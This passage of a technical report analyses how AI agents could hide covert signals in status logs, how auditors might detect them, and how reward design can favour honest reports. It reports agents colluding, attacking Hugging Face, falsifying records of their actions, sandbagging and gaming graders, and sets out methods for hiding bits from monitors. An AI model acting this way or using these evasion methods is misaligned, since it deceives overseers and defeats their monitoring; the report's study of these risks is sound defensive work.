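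The first assumption, that only one value is true, fails in the running example. On ten of the 50 steps, "fine" and "unsure" are equally defensible. If m of the K values are true at a step, the same reasoning gives

H(e) + (1 − e) log₂ m + e log₂(K − m).

With two true values out of four and e = 2%, each report can carry 1.14 bits. The ten borderline steps can then carry 11.4 bits and the other 40 steps 6.9, for a total of about 18 bits per task. Ten of those bits require no wrong reports. In this example, a vague line between two status values lets the agent hide more information than a 2% error allowance on every step does.

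The other assumptions mostly favour the agent and its reader. A reader who doesn't know the true state can't directly identify the wrong reports and will usually learn less. Honest mistakes use up part of the 2% and look like random noise to the reader. The bound is still a maximum in both cases, but finding out how much a real agent leaks requires data.

### How evidence of a signal builds up

An agent also has to avoid looking unusual. The warden in the prisoners' problem only has to detect a hidden message, not decode it. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats this as a statistical test of whether the messages are ordinary and follow a distribution P, or carry hidden content and follow a distribution Q. The warden can err by accusing an innocent sender or by missing a guilty one.

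Cachin measures how easy the two cases are to tell apart by their relative entropy,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Cachin calls a scheme perfectly secure if the relative entropy is zero, because then the warden can do no better than guess.

Suppose an ordinary agent flags 5% of its steps, and one that hides a message in extra warnings flags 8%. Then

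D = 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.08) + 0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.92) ≈ 0.010 bits per report.

These amounts add up when the reports are independent. One 50-step task supplies only about half a bit of evidence, since an ordinary agent would average 2.5 warnings and the other agent four. A thousand reports (20 tasks) supply about ten bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly 1,000 to 1. According to Stein's lemma, a theorem that Cachin applies here, the chance of missing the signal eventually halves with each bit of evidence if the rate of false accusations stays fixed.

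The lemma applies to the long run, and real tests do somewhat worse. With 1,000 reports and a 5% rate of false accusations, an auditor who simply counts warnings would still have strong evidence, missing the change from 5% to 8% in roughly 2% of cases.

All of this requires the auditor to know P, the distribution of an ordinary agent's reports. Cachin warns that the value of such a model depends on how well it fits real messages. The auditor of a trained agent may have no clean sample to compare against. If the agent has been signalling since its training, an auditor who uses its past logs as the baseline will measure a relative entropy of zero, no matter how much information the agent is leaking.

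### Normal rates at the wrong moments

An agent can also keep its overall warning rate normal and move the warnings to other steps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are bad. An ordinary agent flags 80 of the bad steps and, by mistake, 18 of the 900 good ones, for a total of 98 warnings. Another agent also gives 98 warnings, but flags 62 bad steps and 36 good ones. It encodes its message in the 18 missing warnings and 18 extra false alarms.

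An auditor who only counts will find a warning rate of 9.8% in both cases. The relative entropy between the two is zero, so more data won't help the auditor tell them apart.

The difference appears once the auditor knows which steps were bad. Cachin covers this case with conditional relative entropy, which compares the two distributions separately for each circumstance and averages the results. In this example the circumstance is the quality of the step:

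0.1 × D(80% vs 62%) + 0.9 × D(2% vs 4%) ≈ 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.009 ≈ 0.019 bits per report.

After 1,000 reports the auditor has about 19 bits of evidence, almost twice as much as in the earlier example, where the agent openly raised more warnings. Cachin notes that such extra knowledge cannot reduce the relative entropy, provided that the circumstances have the same distribution in both cases. Checking reports against the true state is therefore never a weaker test than counting frequencies, but someone has to find out which steps were bad, and that takes a lot of work.

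It still can't detect the earlier agent that signals only on borderline steps, because the conditional relative entropy is zero in that case too. That scheme needs a message that looks like coin tosses, and encryption can make any message look that way. Gligor points out that, because messages can be encrypted, an auditor who has found a covert channel in the records generally can't recover what was sent through it.

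### Steganographic capacity

Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, define steganographic capacity as the highest rate, in bits per symbol, at which the receiver's chance of misreading the message and the detector's chance of raising an alarm can both be made as small as desired, given long enough messages. Because capacity depends on the detector as well as the channel, the same status log can have a high capacity under one check and none under another.

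If the messages arrive unchanged, the sender can use every sequence that doesn't trigger the detector's alarm. The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of such sequences.

Harmsen and Pearlman give the example of a detector for strings of zeros and ones that raises an alarm if more than half of the digits are ones. It rejects about half of all strings. Halving the number of usable strings reduces the information the sender can convey by only one bit in total, however long the string is, so the capacity remains one bit per digit.

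A stricter rule for the status log still leaves room for hidden information. Suppose an auditor investigates any 50-step task with more than five warnings, meaning reports other than "fine". The agent can still place warnings on up to five steps and choose one of three values for each. That allows about 534 million different logs, or 29 bits of information, down from 100 bits without the rule. Checking the reports for accuracy would reduce the number further.

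Harmsen and Pearlman prove that applying a second detector to the same messages can never raise the capacity, because a sequence then has to pass both. They also found an exception that matters when software rewrites a log between two detectors. For example, one detector might reject signals with a positive average and another might reject signals with a negative average. Applied one right after the other, they block nearly everything. But if a step in between reverses the sign, every signal that passes the first detector also passes the second. A designer who converts or summarises the log between two detectors should therefore test the whole chain rather than each detector on its own.

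Their proof assumes that the sender knows the detector, which makes the result a worst case. The definition also leaves out false accusations, so a detector that rejects every log brings the capacity to zero even though it makes the channel unusable.

### The square-root law and how a sender escapes it

An agent that disturbs the normal pattern finds it harder to hide over time, because evidence adds up with every report. It can compensate by disturbing the pattern less. If it raises its warning rate from 5% to 6.5% instead of 8%, the evidence per report is 0.003 bits instead of 0.010. Halving the shift here cuts the evidence to less than a third, and halving a very small shift cuts it to about a quarter.

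If the agent sends four times as many reports and wants the auditor's total evidence to stay the same, it has to halve its shift. It then makes half as many changes per hundred reports, so it has only twice as many changes in total to hide a message in. This is the square-root law, under which the amount a sender can safely hide grows with the square root of the number of symbols. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cover object four times as large, which can hold only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk of detection.

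The exact growth rate depends on how the channel is modeled. In a channel without noise, a sender can safely alter about √n of n symbols and hide about √n × log n bits, according to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016). The log n factor arises because the position of each change also carries information, and a longer log offers more positions. A status log is this kind of channel, since the reader usually sees exactly the values the agent sent.

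Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, caution that the law is not universal. In some models, the length of the hidden message grows in direct proportion to the number of symbols. They attribute the difference to disagreement over which hiding methods are realistic.

The law applies to senders that leave some trace. Filler's dissertation on steganography states it for imperfect systems. A sender that exactly matches the distribution of normal reports adds no evidence with any report, so it can hide the same number of bits in each one however long the log gets. Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, derive the capacity under this condition. In the simplest case they study, with two-valued symbols and a limit on the share that the sender may change, perfect secrecy doesn't reduce the capacity.

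The sender doesn't always need to know the usual distribution of reports. If reports are independent and their rates don't change, "fine, unsure" and "unsure, fine" are equally likely, whatever those rates are. An agent can send one bit by choosing the order, without changing any statistic of the log. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extends a method for independent symbols to sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The sender and receiver don't need to share a secret in advance. In a status log, however, a swap can put "fine" on a bad step, and an auditor who knows the true states could notice.

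Unlike most sources, a language model gives a sender an explicit list of probabilities for the next token. Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L^2 · M = C^2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, used these probabilities with Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their program splits the possible next tokens into two groups of nearly equal total probability. It chooses the first group to send a 0 or the second to send a 1, then splits that group again if it can. A receiver who runs the same model with the same prompt can work out which group each token came from.

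The entropy of the token probabilities limits how much each token can hide, and it averaged 1.15 bits across about a million positions. At about 40% of positions only one token was possible, so the program could hide nothing there. The method also left traces because the two groups were never exactly equal. Gaure and colleagues' test results looked nearly normal only when the rate fell below 0.5 bits per token. Yan and colleagues list several newer methods that avoid this flaw by keeping the model's distribution exactly unchanged at every step. All these methods rely on outside software that takes over the sampling step, so they show what a tampered server could do, not what a model could do by itself.

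The same limit applies to a status report. An agent that exactly matches an ordinary agent's report probabilities can hide a full bit on a borderline step, but only 0.14 bits on average where the ordinary agent would report "fine" 98% of the time and "unsure" otherwise. These probabilities must take into account everything the auditor knows about the step.

An agent that can hide ten bits in one task through an exact match can hide 1,000 bits in 100 tasks. If it hides ten bits in the first task but leaves traces, the plain square-root law limits it to about 100 bits over the same 100 tasks.

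### What a few bits can do

Capacity measures the rate a channel can sustain over long messages, so a channel with zero capacity can still carry a short one. Moskowitz and Kang show this with a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero as more bits are sent, so the capacity is zero, but the sender can still deliver four bits without error in 15 units of time.

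Under the proposed "small message criterion", a designer specifies how many bits may leak, over what period and with what reliability, and checks the system against these limits as well as the channel's capacity.

Two agents that already share a plan need only one bit to signal the start, such as "need help" at step 17. Sending it takes one report, and even a limit of 0.1% wrong reports permits one false report in every 20 tasks. The signal is limited by its reliability. If ordinary tasks produce "need help" at step 17 in 2% of cases, the second agent will start by mistake in 2% of the tasks where the first agent sent no signal. The agents can reduce that risk by agreeing on two reports instead of one.

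An agent would need many tasks to send a long secret. At the maximum of 8.7 bits per task, it would need eight tasks to send a 64-bit encryption key. If at most 0.1% of its reports could be wrong, it would need 99. The agent would also have to keep track of which part it had already sent, which is difficult if it starts every task without any memory of the last one.

The value of the secret matters as much as its length. Gligor compares two systems. One processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak one image in about 200 seconds, but fewer than 0.2% of the images in an hour, and Gligor considers this threat negligible. The other system generates 64-bit keys valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second could leak one of these keys in under 11 minutes, and Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002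 bits per second.

Such cases show the weakness of general thresholds. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings and recommended that systems be able to audit channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. Gligor concedes in his guide that the two lower limits don't follow from any specific policy. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) argued that many applications shouldn't tolerate even slow covert channels.

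If each step takes ten seconds, a task lasts 500 seconds, and the status log's 8.7 bits per task come to about 0.017 bits per second, well below the old guideline's threshold for auditing. Even at this rate, the agent could leak a 64-bit key in a little over an hour. Eight copies of the agent, each holding the same key and sending a different part of it, could leak it in about eight minutes.

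## Working out who could read a hidden signal, and whether models can send one

Hidden capacity does no harm unless someone can use it. The agent in the example could hide about 18 bits in one task, but they leak a secret only if some reader can interpret the choice between "fine" and "unsure". Four conditions have to hold together:

- The agent has information worth passing on.
- The agent and the reader interpret the signal in the same way.
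- Both have a motive, which here means only that their rewards or instructions favour sending and using the signal.
- The reader has the power to act on what it learns.

### Four possible readers

| Reader | What a hidden signal could convey | Possible source of a shared interpretation | What the reader could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting as controller | A request to let a breach pass | Same weights, joint training, or experience of earlier tasks | Let the task continue |
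| Another agent that sees the log | A fact it must not know, or a signal to start | Same weights or similar training | Use its own tools |
| The same model later in the task | A note that outlasts the text around it | Same weights and instructions | Change the rest of its work |
| A later model trained on the logs | A habit or preference | Similar starting weights | Behave differently once in use |

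A model acting as controller already knows the published meanings of the status reports, so a hidden signal can affect its decisions only where its instructions leave it a choice. For example, it might be allowed to decide whether a reported breach is serious enough to stop the task. The agent could accurately report "rule broken" at step 31, but use its choice of reports at earlier borderline steps to ask for leniency. An auditor would then find an accurate log and a poor decision by the controller.

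Another agent may have more ways to act on a hidden signal because it has its own tools. If it handles payments and isn't supposed to know which customers are in debt, one bit per customer is enough to change how it treats them.

A model usually has little reason to send itself hidden signals, since its context (the text it has processed so far) already contains what it wrote earlier. But if software trims the context during a long task and keeps the column of status values, the model would be reading a code it wrote itself earlier in the same task. Theron's experiments with artificial confidence ratings suggest that such ratings can influence a model's later steps. Training can also lead a model to encode reasoning for its own use.

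A later model trained on the logs needs no motive or agreed code to pick up a hidden signal, because training changes the model directly. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied an effect of this kind in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything else and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the sequences. In one set-up, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

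The effect was fragile. The share fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. This dependence on LoRA may not hold in every case, because earlier experiments also found the effect in OpenAI models, using a fine-tuning service whose method is not public. Nief and colleagues did not test status tokens, which vary far less than strings of digits.

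### What a rule-based controller removes

If a model acts as the controller, a designer can replace it with a few lines of ordinary code that map each status value to one action. Such a controller cannot decode a hidden message or agree to overlook a breach. The reporting model can still game it, because a false "fine" always makes the controller continue.

Another agent may still have access to the stored log, the reporting agent may see its own earlier reports, and developers may later train on the logs. The controller's rule can also pass on a signal through the actions it triggers. If "unsure" always triggers a search for evidence and "need help" always calls a stronger model, the search service and the stronger model can each infer the status value from being contacted, without reading the log. A designer therefore has to trace who can see the controller's actions as well as who can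 read the log.

### How models could share an interpretation

Simmons's prisoners needed secret keys that both already held, but copies of one model may not need to arrange keys in advance. *Secret Collusion*, an essay that summarises research from 2024, explains this through common knowledge, meaning knowledge that each side has, knows the other has, and so on. If two agents have identical parameters and know it, everything stored in those parameters can be common knowledge between them.

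People can also coordinate without talking. Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often succeed by choosing numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. These are called focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions like this from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

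They measured success by the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who choose option j. If seven of ten copies of an agent choose "need help" and three choose "unsure", the index is (42 + 6) / 90, or about 0.53. Independent random choices among four values would give 0.25 on average.

When the instructions asked players to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Longer reasoning did not help. Models from the same family coordinated much better with one another because their answers varied less. Copies of one agent are therefore more likely to choose the same code than models from different developers.

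A familiar order can give a sender and receiver a complete code before they interact. Dineen and colleagues asked models to match four values with four sentences about the weather. Senders and receivers, asked separately, preferred the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When the sender used that order, a new receiver identified every value without any prior interaction. When the researchers assigned the sentences in a way that conflicted with that order, new receivers got every value wrong at first, but feedback corrected this by the eighth round.

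The agent's four status values also run from good to bad, so it might be able to signal a secret with a similar scale, such as how much a customer owes, without any prior agreement with the reader. This is an inference from the weather result and may not hold for every set of messages, since the preferred order gave little advantage with sentences about inspections.

An interpretation that comes from shared weights makes a weak secret code, because a designer with the same model can ask another copy how it would read the log. A reader that shares the code may also fail to apply it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave three models the same 158 texts with hidden messages. One model recovered 157 messages, another 19 and the third only one. The best reader had written 153 of the texts itself, which fits the idea that a model reads its own habits best, although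 it may just have been the most skilled. In the larger collection of 7,200 texts, the researchers found 168 that verifiably contained a message the reader had missed, so a failed reading is poor evidence that the sender hid nothing.

### When collusion would pay

*Secret Collusion* defines collusion as coordination between agents that departs from the rules their designers intended, and calls it secret when the agents coordinate through messages that look harmless. The threat model assumes that agents do better on their main goal by colluding and that overseers punish them if they are caught. Under these assumptions, agents benefit from hiding their collusion from overseers.

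Suppose two agents each earn 10 points by working normally and 14 by colluding, with a penalty of 20 if overseers catch them. If the chance of being caught is p, colluding earns an average of 14 − 20p points, which is more than working normally earns whenever p is below 20%. If overseers catch open collusion 90% of the time but hidden collusion only 5% of the time, open collusion earns an average of −4 points and hidden collusion earns 13. As with gaming, the agents don't need to plan anything for this to happen.

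Models could already be able to send hidden signals before deployment, learn to through joint training, or develop the ability while in use. According to the essay, codes that emerge from unrestricted joint training should be easy to notice, because messages drift away from natural language when only reward shapes them. A status log would not show this drift. If developers train an agent and a controller model together on a shared reward, the word "unsure" can acquire a private meaning while looking the same as before.

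*Secret Collusion* also lists conditions that would make hidden coordination unlikely. The agents would lack the skill and the tools for it, overseers would know normal behaviour well while the agents knew little about the monitoring, and any anomaly would lead to a reset. The agents would then have to acquire the whole skill at once, because clumsy early attempts would expose them. According to the essay, probably no real system meets all these conditions perfectly.

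### Evidence about motive and consistency

One objection to the threat model is that current models may have no motive to collude, or may not follow through. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Colosseum* with teams of agents that shared work such as scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents in a team a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel.

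With 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair gained some advantage over the rest of the team. This is weak evidence, because about half the models would show some gain by chance if the channel had no effect. The pair's messages looked clearly more collusive to a judge model with only two of the 19. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, both counts rose to 15.

Nakamura and colleagues also describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages but often choose ordinary actions. A hidden code requires more consistency, since each lapse by the sender gives the reader a wrong or missing bit. The researchers infer collusion from behaviour, and they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the benefit of having an extra channel.

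An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides stronger evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, agents noticed that they all installed software from the same internal store. One found that it could create folders there and used a folder name to ask for help.

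Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored their work. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject solutions obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some records of their own actions, in what appeared to be small tests.

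All four conditions for a harmful signal were present. The agents had discoveries to share, a common aim and tools to act with. They also understood one another's terse messages unusually well, which METR suggests may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Some apparently saved notes on the board so that the notes would survive a reset of an agent's memory to an earlier state. In practice, then, the reader of a signal could be the same model at a later time.

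The agents did not use steganography. The board was a covert channel because OpenAI never meant folder names to carry messages, but the messages were open text that investigators could read. Agents encoded files in a standard format to transfer them and signed some messages to prove who had sent them, but neither step hid the communication. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether the agents could have used a hidden code. It does weaken the argument from lack of motive, and it gives designers a reason to list the readers that can access a log in practice, including unauthorized ones.

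The agents also cooperated unevenly. Some gave up their chance of success to run experiments for the group, while others ignored requests to wait, accidentally impersonated one another or acted on false predictions.

### Tests of skill

Three evaluations bear on whether models can send a hidden signal. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, first posted in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, found that models could not hide short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could if they had unmonitored space to work in and a way to coordinate on a scheme.

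In *NEST*, released in February, Karpov (2026) tested 28 models on a hidden counting task. In the easiest version, Claude Opus 4.5 conveyed 92% of the hidden numbers correctly. Five models were also given hidden mathematical problems, and none solved a problem while hiding its reasoning in ordinary text.

In the autumn 2026 experiment by Dineen and colleagues, models tried to pass a private value with four possibilities by choosing among four summaries. The best of the nine pairings, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 95% accuracy. Five other pairings also did better than the 25% expected by chance, and the remaining three stayed near it.

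The last result is the most relevant to status reports. In the other two evaluations, a model had to write natural-looking text that also carried a hidden message, so failure may reflect difficulty with writing. An agent that picks one of four status values doesn't have to write any text. A sender and receiver can also agree on a code more easily when there are few messages. Four secrets can be matched one-to-one with four messages in only 24 ways. If the sender keeps to one of them, a receiver that never repeats a failed guess for the same message will make at most three mistakes per message, or twelve in all. On the agent's borderline steps, there are only two ways to match "fine" and "unsure" with 0 and 1.

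The experiment differs from a status log in several ways, most of which made communication easier. The receiver was a model that learned from a record of earlier rounds, and without that record its accuracy fell to near chance. Both models were told to maximise the team's score, and after each round they learned whether the receiver had guessed correctly. In games where this feedback stopped after eight rounds, final accuracy was about 29 percentage points lower than in games where it continued.

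The sender could also use any of the four messages in every round, because all four faithfully summarized the same report. An agent that has to report accurately can choose between messages only on borderline steps. To read a hidden signal, the reader would need to know which steps were borderline, and a reader that sees only the log cannot tell a signal from an ordinary "unsure".

No monitor screened the four prepared messages. In a separate part of the study, a monitor checked updates that the models wrote themselves, and two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol still reached 98.8%. But the monitor could not see the pair's shared history, and success again earned a reward.

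Accuracy also depended on which model sent the signals and which read them. GPT-5.6 Sol could read signals from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but Claude Sonnet 5 read GPT-5.6 Sol's signals no better than chance. A designer who tests whether one model can read an agent's signals therefore learns little about whether another model can.

These results do not extend to a rule-based controller, which learns nothing from one task to the next. A model acting as controller is closer to the receiver in the game if it reads the agent's reports over hundreds of tasks, remembers them and sees how each task ended. A shared score for finished tasks could then give the two models an incentive to use hidden signals, if the hidden information helps them finish more tasks.

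## Setting rewards so that an accurate report pays best

Two models trained on a shared score can learn to pass hidden signals, and even a single model can learn to send false reports openly if its score is badly chosen. A designer therefore has to work out which report scores highest in each situation the agent will meet.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Guo and colleagues used one reward for a confidence score and another for the "uncertain" marker. A model that states confidence p earns 2p − p² if its answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the average reward is

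q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, it earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60%, 0.27 by stating 90% and 0.20 by stating 100%. Statisticians call a reward with this property a proper scoring rule.

An accurate report earns q² on average, so the model also gains by picking the answer most likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed the same reward in another form. The model earns one point for a right answer and in every case loses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward.

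Damani and colleagues warn that not every proper scoring rule would work here. Suppose a designer replaces the Brier score with a logarithmic one, which adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% would get an average reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0%. The Brier version removes this incentive because accurately reporting a probability q gives an average reward of q², which is never below zero.

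In a model with 7 billion parameters, Damani and colleagues reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a version rewarded only for right answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the other version. The improvement therefore carried over to new questions, but a designer can't assume that the model's stated confidence will be as accurate on them.

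The scoring rule determines which report scores best, but training may not teach the model to give that report. When Guo and colleagues asked for confidence as a decimal, the model reported more than 50% confidence for 3.0% of its wrong answers. With an integer-style format and the same scoring rule, the share was 25.5%.

A proper scoring rule also does little to prevent hidden signals, because small misstatements barely lower the reward. A model can give a two-decimal score any last digit by moving the score at most 0.05 from the true chance. This lowers the average reward by at most 0.05², or 0.0025 points, and the choice among ten digits can carry up to 3.3 bits.

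### Where a warning starts to pay

The model can only include the marker as a warning or leave it out, so the rewards have to set the confidence level below which it should warn. Guo and colleagues gave a right answer 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer −2 without it and 0 with it. They also subtracted 0.5 points for each marker beyond the second, up to 2 points, which the calculation below ignores.

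With a chance q of being right, the two choices earn on average:

- with the marker: 3.5q + 0(1 − q) = 3.5q
- without the marker: 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2.

The marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5q is greater than 7q − 2, that is, when q is below 2 / 3.5 = 4/7, or about 57%.

The dividing line depends on only two differences. Here, a needless warning loses 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 points, and a warning on a wrong answer gains 0 − (−2) = 2 points. The dividing line is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

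In the running example, "unsure" means that the chance of error is one in five or more, so the line should be at q = 0.8. With Guo and colleagues' numbers, an agent would learn to report "fine" on a step with a 40% chance of error. To match the published meaning of "unsure", the reward gained by flagging an error has to be four times the reward lost by a needless warning. If the other three rewards stay the same, the reward for a silent error has to be −6 instead of −2.

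Guo and colleagues' development work provides a rough test of this reasoning. In an earlier version, the four rewards were 5, 1, 0 and −1, which puts the line at q = 0.2. The trained model used the marker in 40.0% of its answers, compared with 57.5% under the final rewards. The rise fits the prediction, although the final version also added the penalty for repeated markers. The final version caught more errors, but it also marked about 36% of right answers, up from about 16%.

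Near the dividing line, the choice hardly affects the reward. At q = 0.55, the marker adds less than 0.1 points to the model's reward, and at exactly 4/7 it adds nothing. Rewards of this kind therefore can't determine what an agent reports on borderline steps, where it could hide a signal without reducing accuracy.

### When the controller changes the payoffs

These calculations assume that the report has no effect on the answer. In practice, the controller reacts to the report, which can move the dividing line. The next two cases illustrate this using Guo and colleagues' rewards, but they were constructed for this report and are not experimental results.

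Suppose a warning brings help that raises the chance of being right by 0.2. The average reward for warning becomes 3.5(q + 0.2), which exceeds the average reward for silence whenever q is below 2.7 / 3.5, or about 0.77. An agent with a 70% chance of being right will now warn, though it would have stayed silent before.

Now suppose a warning brings no help and loses the agent 1 point, perhaps because the controller uses up time the agent needed. The average reward for warning falls to 3.5q − 1, so warning is the better choice only when q is below 1 / 3.5, or about 0.29. An agent with a 60% chance of being wrong will stay silent.

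| Situation | A warning pays when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| Earlier rewards: 5, 1, 0, −1 | 0.20 |
| Final rewards, and a warning costs 1 extra point | 0.29 |
| Final rewards: 5, 3.5, 0, −2 | 0.57 |
| Final rewards, and a warning brings help worth 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Published line in the running example: 5, 3.5, 0, −6 | 0.80 |

An agent can learn to warn too often or too rarely in this way without any intent to deceive.

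A stated confidence has the same weakness. Suppose the controller fetches help whenever the agent states less than 70%, and help again raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. If an agent with a 72% chance of being right states 72%, its average reward is 0.72², or 0.52. If it states 69%, the help raises its chance to 92% and its average reward to 0.79. The agent therefore gets more reward for stating 69%, even under a proper scoring rule, although that figure is wrong both before and after the help arrives.

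Most theory of scoring rules excludes cases where the forecaster can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this exclusion to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome. It also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem within its model.

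In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) look for rules that favour a fixed point, a forecast that is accurate once made, such as the 72% above but not the 69%. When there are two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on them, they can bring the highest-scoring report as close to a fixed point as they like. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, which is one more reason to score doubt and misconduct separately instead of asking for a single forecast over "right", "wrong" and "rule broken".

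The simplest way to discourage an agent from giving needless warnings to get help is to grade its unaided work. The agent commits to an answer and a report, and the scoring program grades both before help arrives, so the help can't raise the agent's score.

This remedy fails when the controller blocks an action, because nobody then learns whether the action would have been harmful. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a 2011 result by Chen and colleagues, in which a decision maker gets accurate forecasts by sometimes choosing at random among all available actions. A designer could do this in training by having the controller ignore a random share of warnings in a sealed test environment and record what happens. In real use, people will rarely agree to let a suspected breach go ahead to measure the result.

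### Paying for honesty separately

Reports of misconduct need larger changes to the rewards. In the earlier example, a false "fine" after a breach earned 8.5 points on average, while a true "rule broken" earned 0. The true report would earn more if auditors caught more than one breach in three instead of one in twenty, or if they still caught one in twenty but the penalty exceeded 190 points instead of 20.

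A bonus for admitting a breach can also encourage the agent to commit one. Suppose a true report of "rule broken" earns 9 points. On a hard task that the agent can complete honestly only half the time, honest work earns an average of 5 points, so the agent scores higher by breaking a rule and reporting it.

OpenAI's confessions method keeps the two rewards separate. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model finishes its answer and is then asked for a confession. The confession lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether the answer did so and names any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can still earn the full confession reward by admitting it.

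The argument for the method relies on the claim that honesty is the "path of least resistance". Barak and colleagues imagine a programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training will favour tricking the grader.

If the judge of confessions is just as easy to fool, a false confession also succeeds half the time. A true confession still earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time. This is likely, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated and the judge only has to check that line, whereas a judge of the original answer has to look for every possible fault.

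To test this, Barak and colleagues used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with prescribed word counts. It learned to print the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count, and the judge often accepted it. During training, the judge became worse at recognising answers that broke the word limits. But the accuracy of the confessions about those answers rose and eventually approached 100%, even though the same weak judge had rewarded them.

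This is good evidence that a judge can reward honest admissions of a fault it would not have found, but weaker evidence about how training affects honesty, because the experiment had no comparison run without confession training. In Barak and colleagues' wider tests, the clearest change was that the model more often stated a failure outright instead of expressing uncertainty about whether the bad behaviour had occurred.

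One of those tests, on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), had the opposite result. The model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it appeared to confess fully in a smaller share of the cases where it sandbagged. Barak and colleagues read the examples and found that the model usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it did so to stay below the limit. They call these cases borderline, but for someone deciding whether to trust the model, the missing reason matters most.

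A separate reward can teach an agent to admit only the breaches it recognises, but agents do seem to recognise them in many cases. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined coding tasks in which a test conflicted with the written specification. In 454 of 467 episodes of cheating, two judge models agreed that the agent's reasoning showed it had recognised the conflict. The agents' reports to the user varied widely by model, and many used a neutral phrase such as "compatibility value" without admitting that the code broke the specification.

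A fixed set of status values would rule out such phrases, because the agent would have to choose between "rule broken" and another value. The possibility of being checked may not be enough to make it choose correctly. When the researchers hinted at an auditor, two of the models considered the risk of detection more often but did not cheat less.

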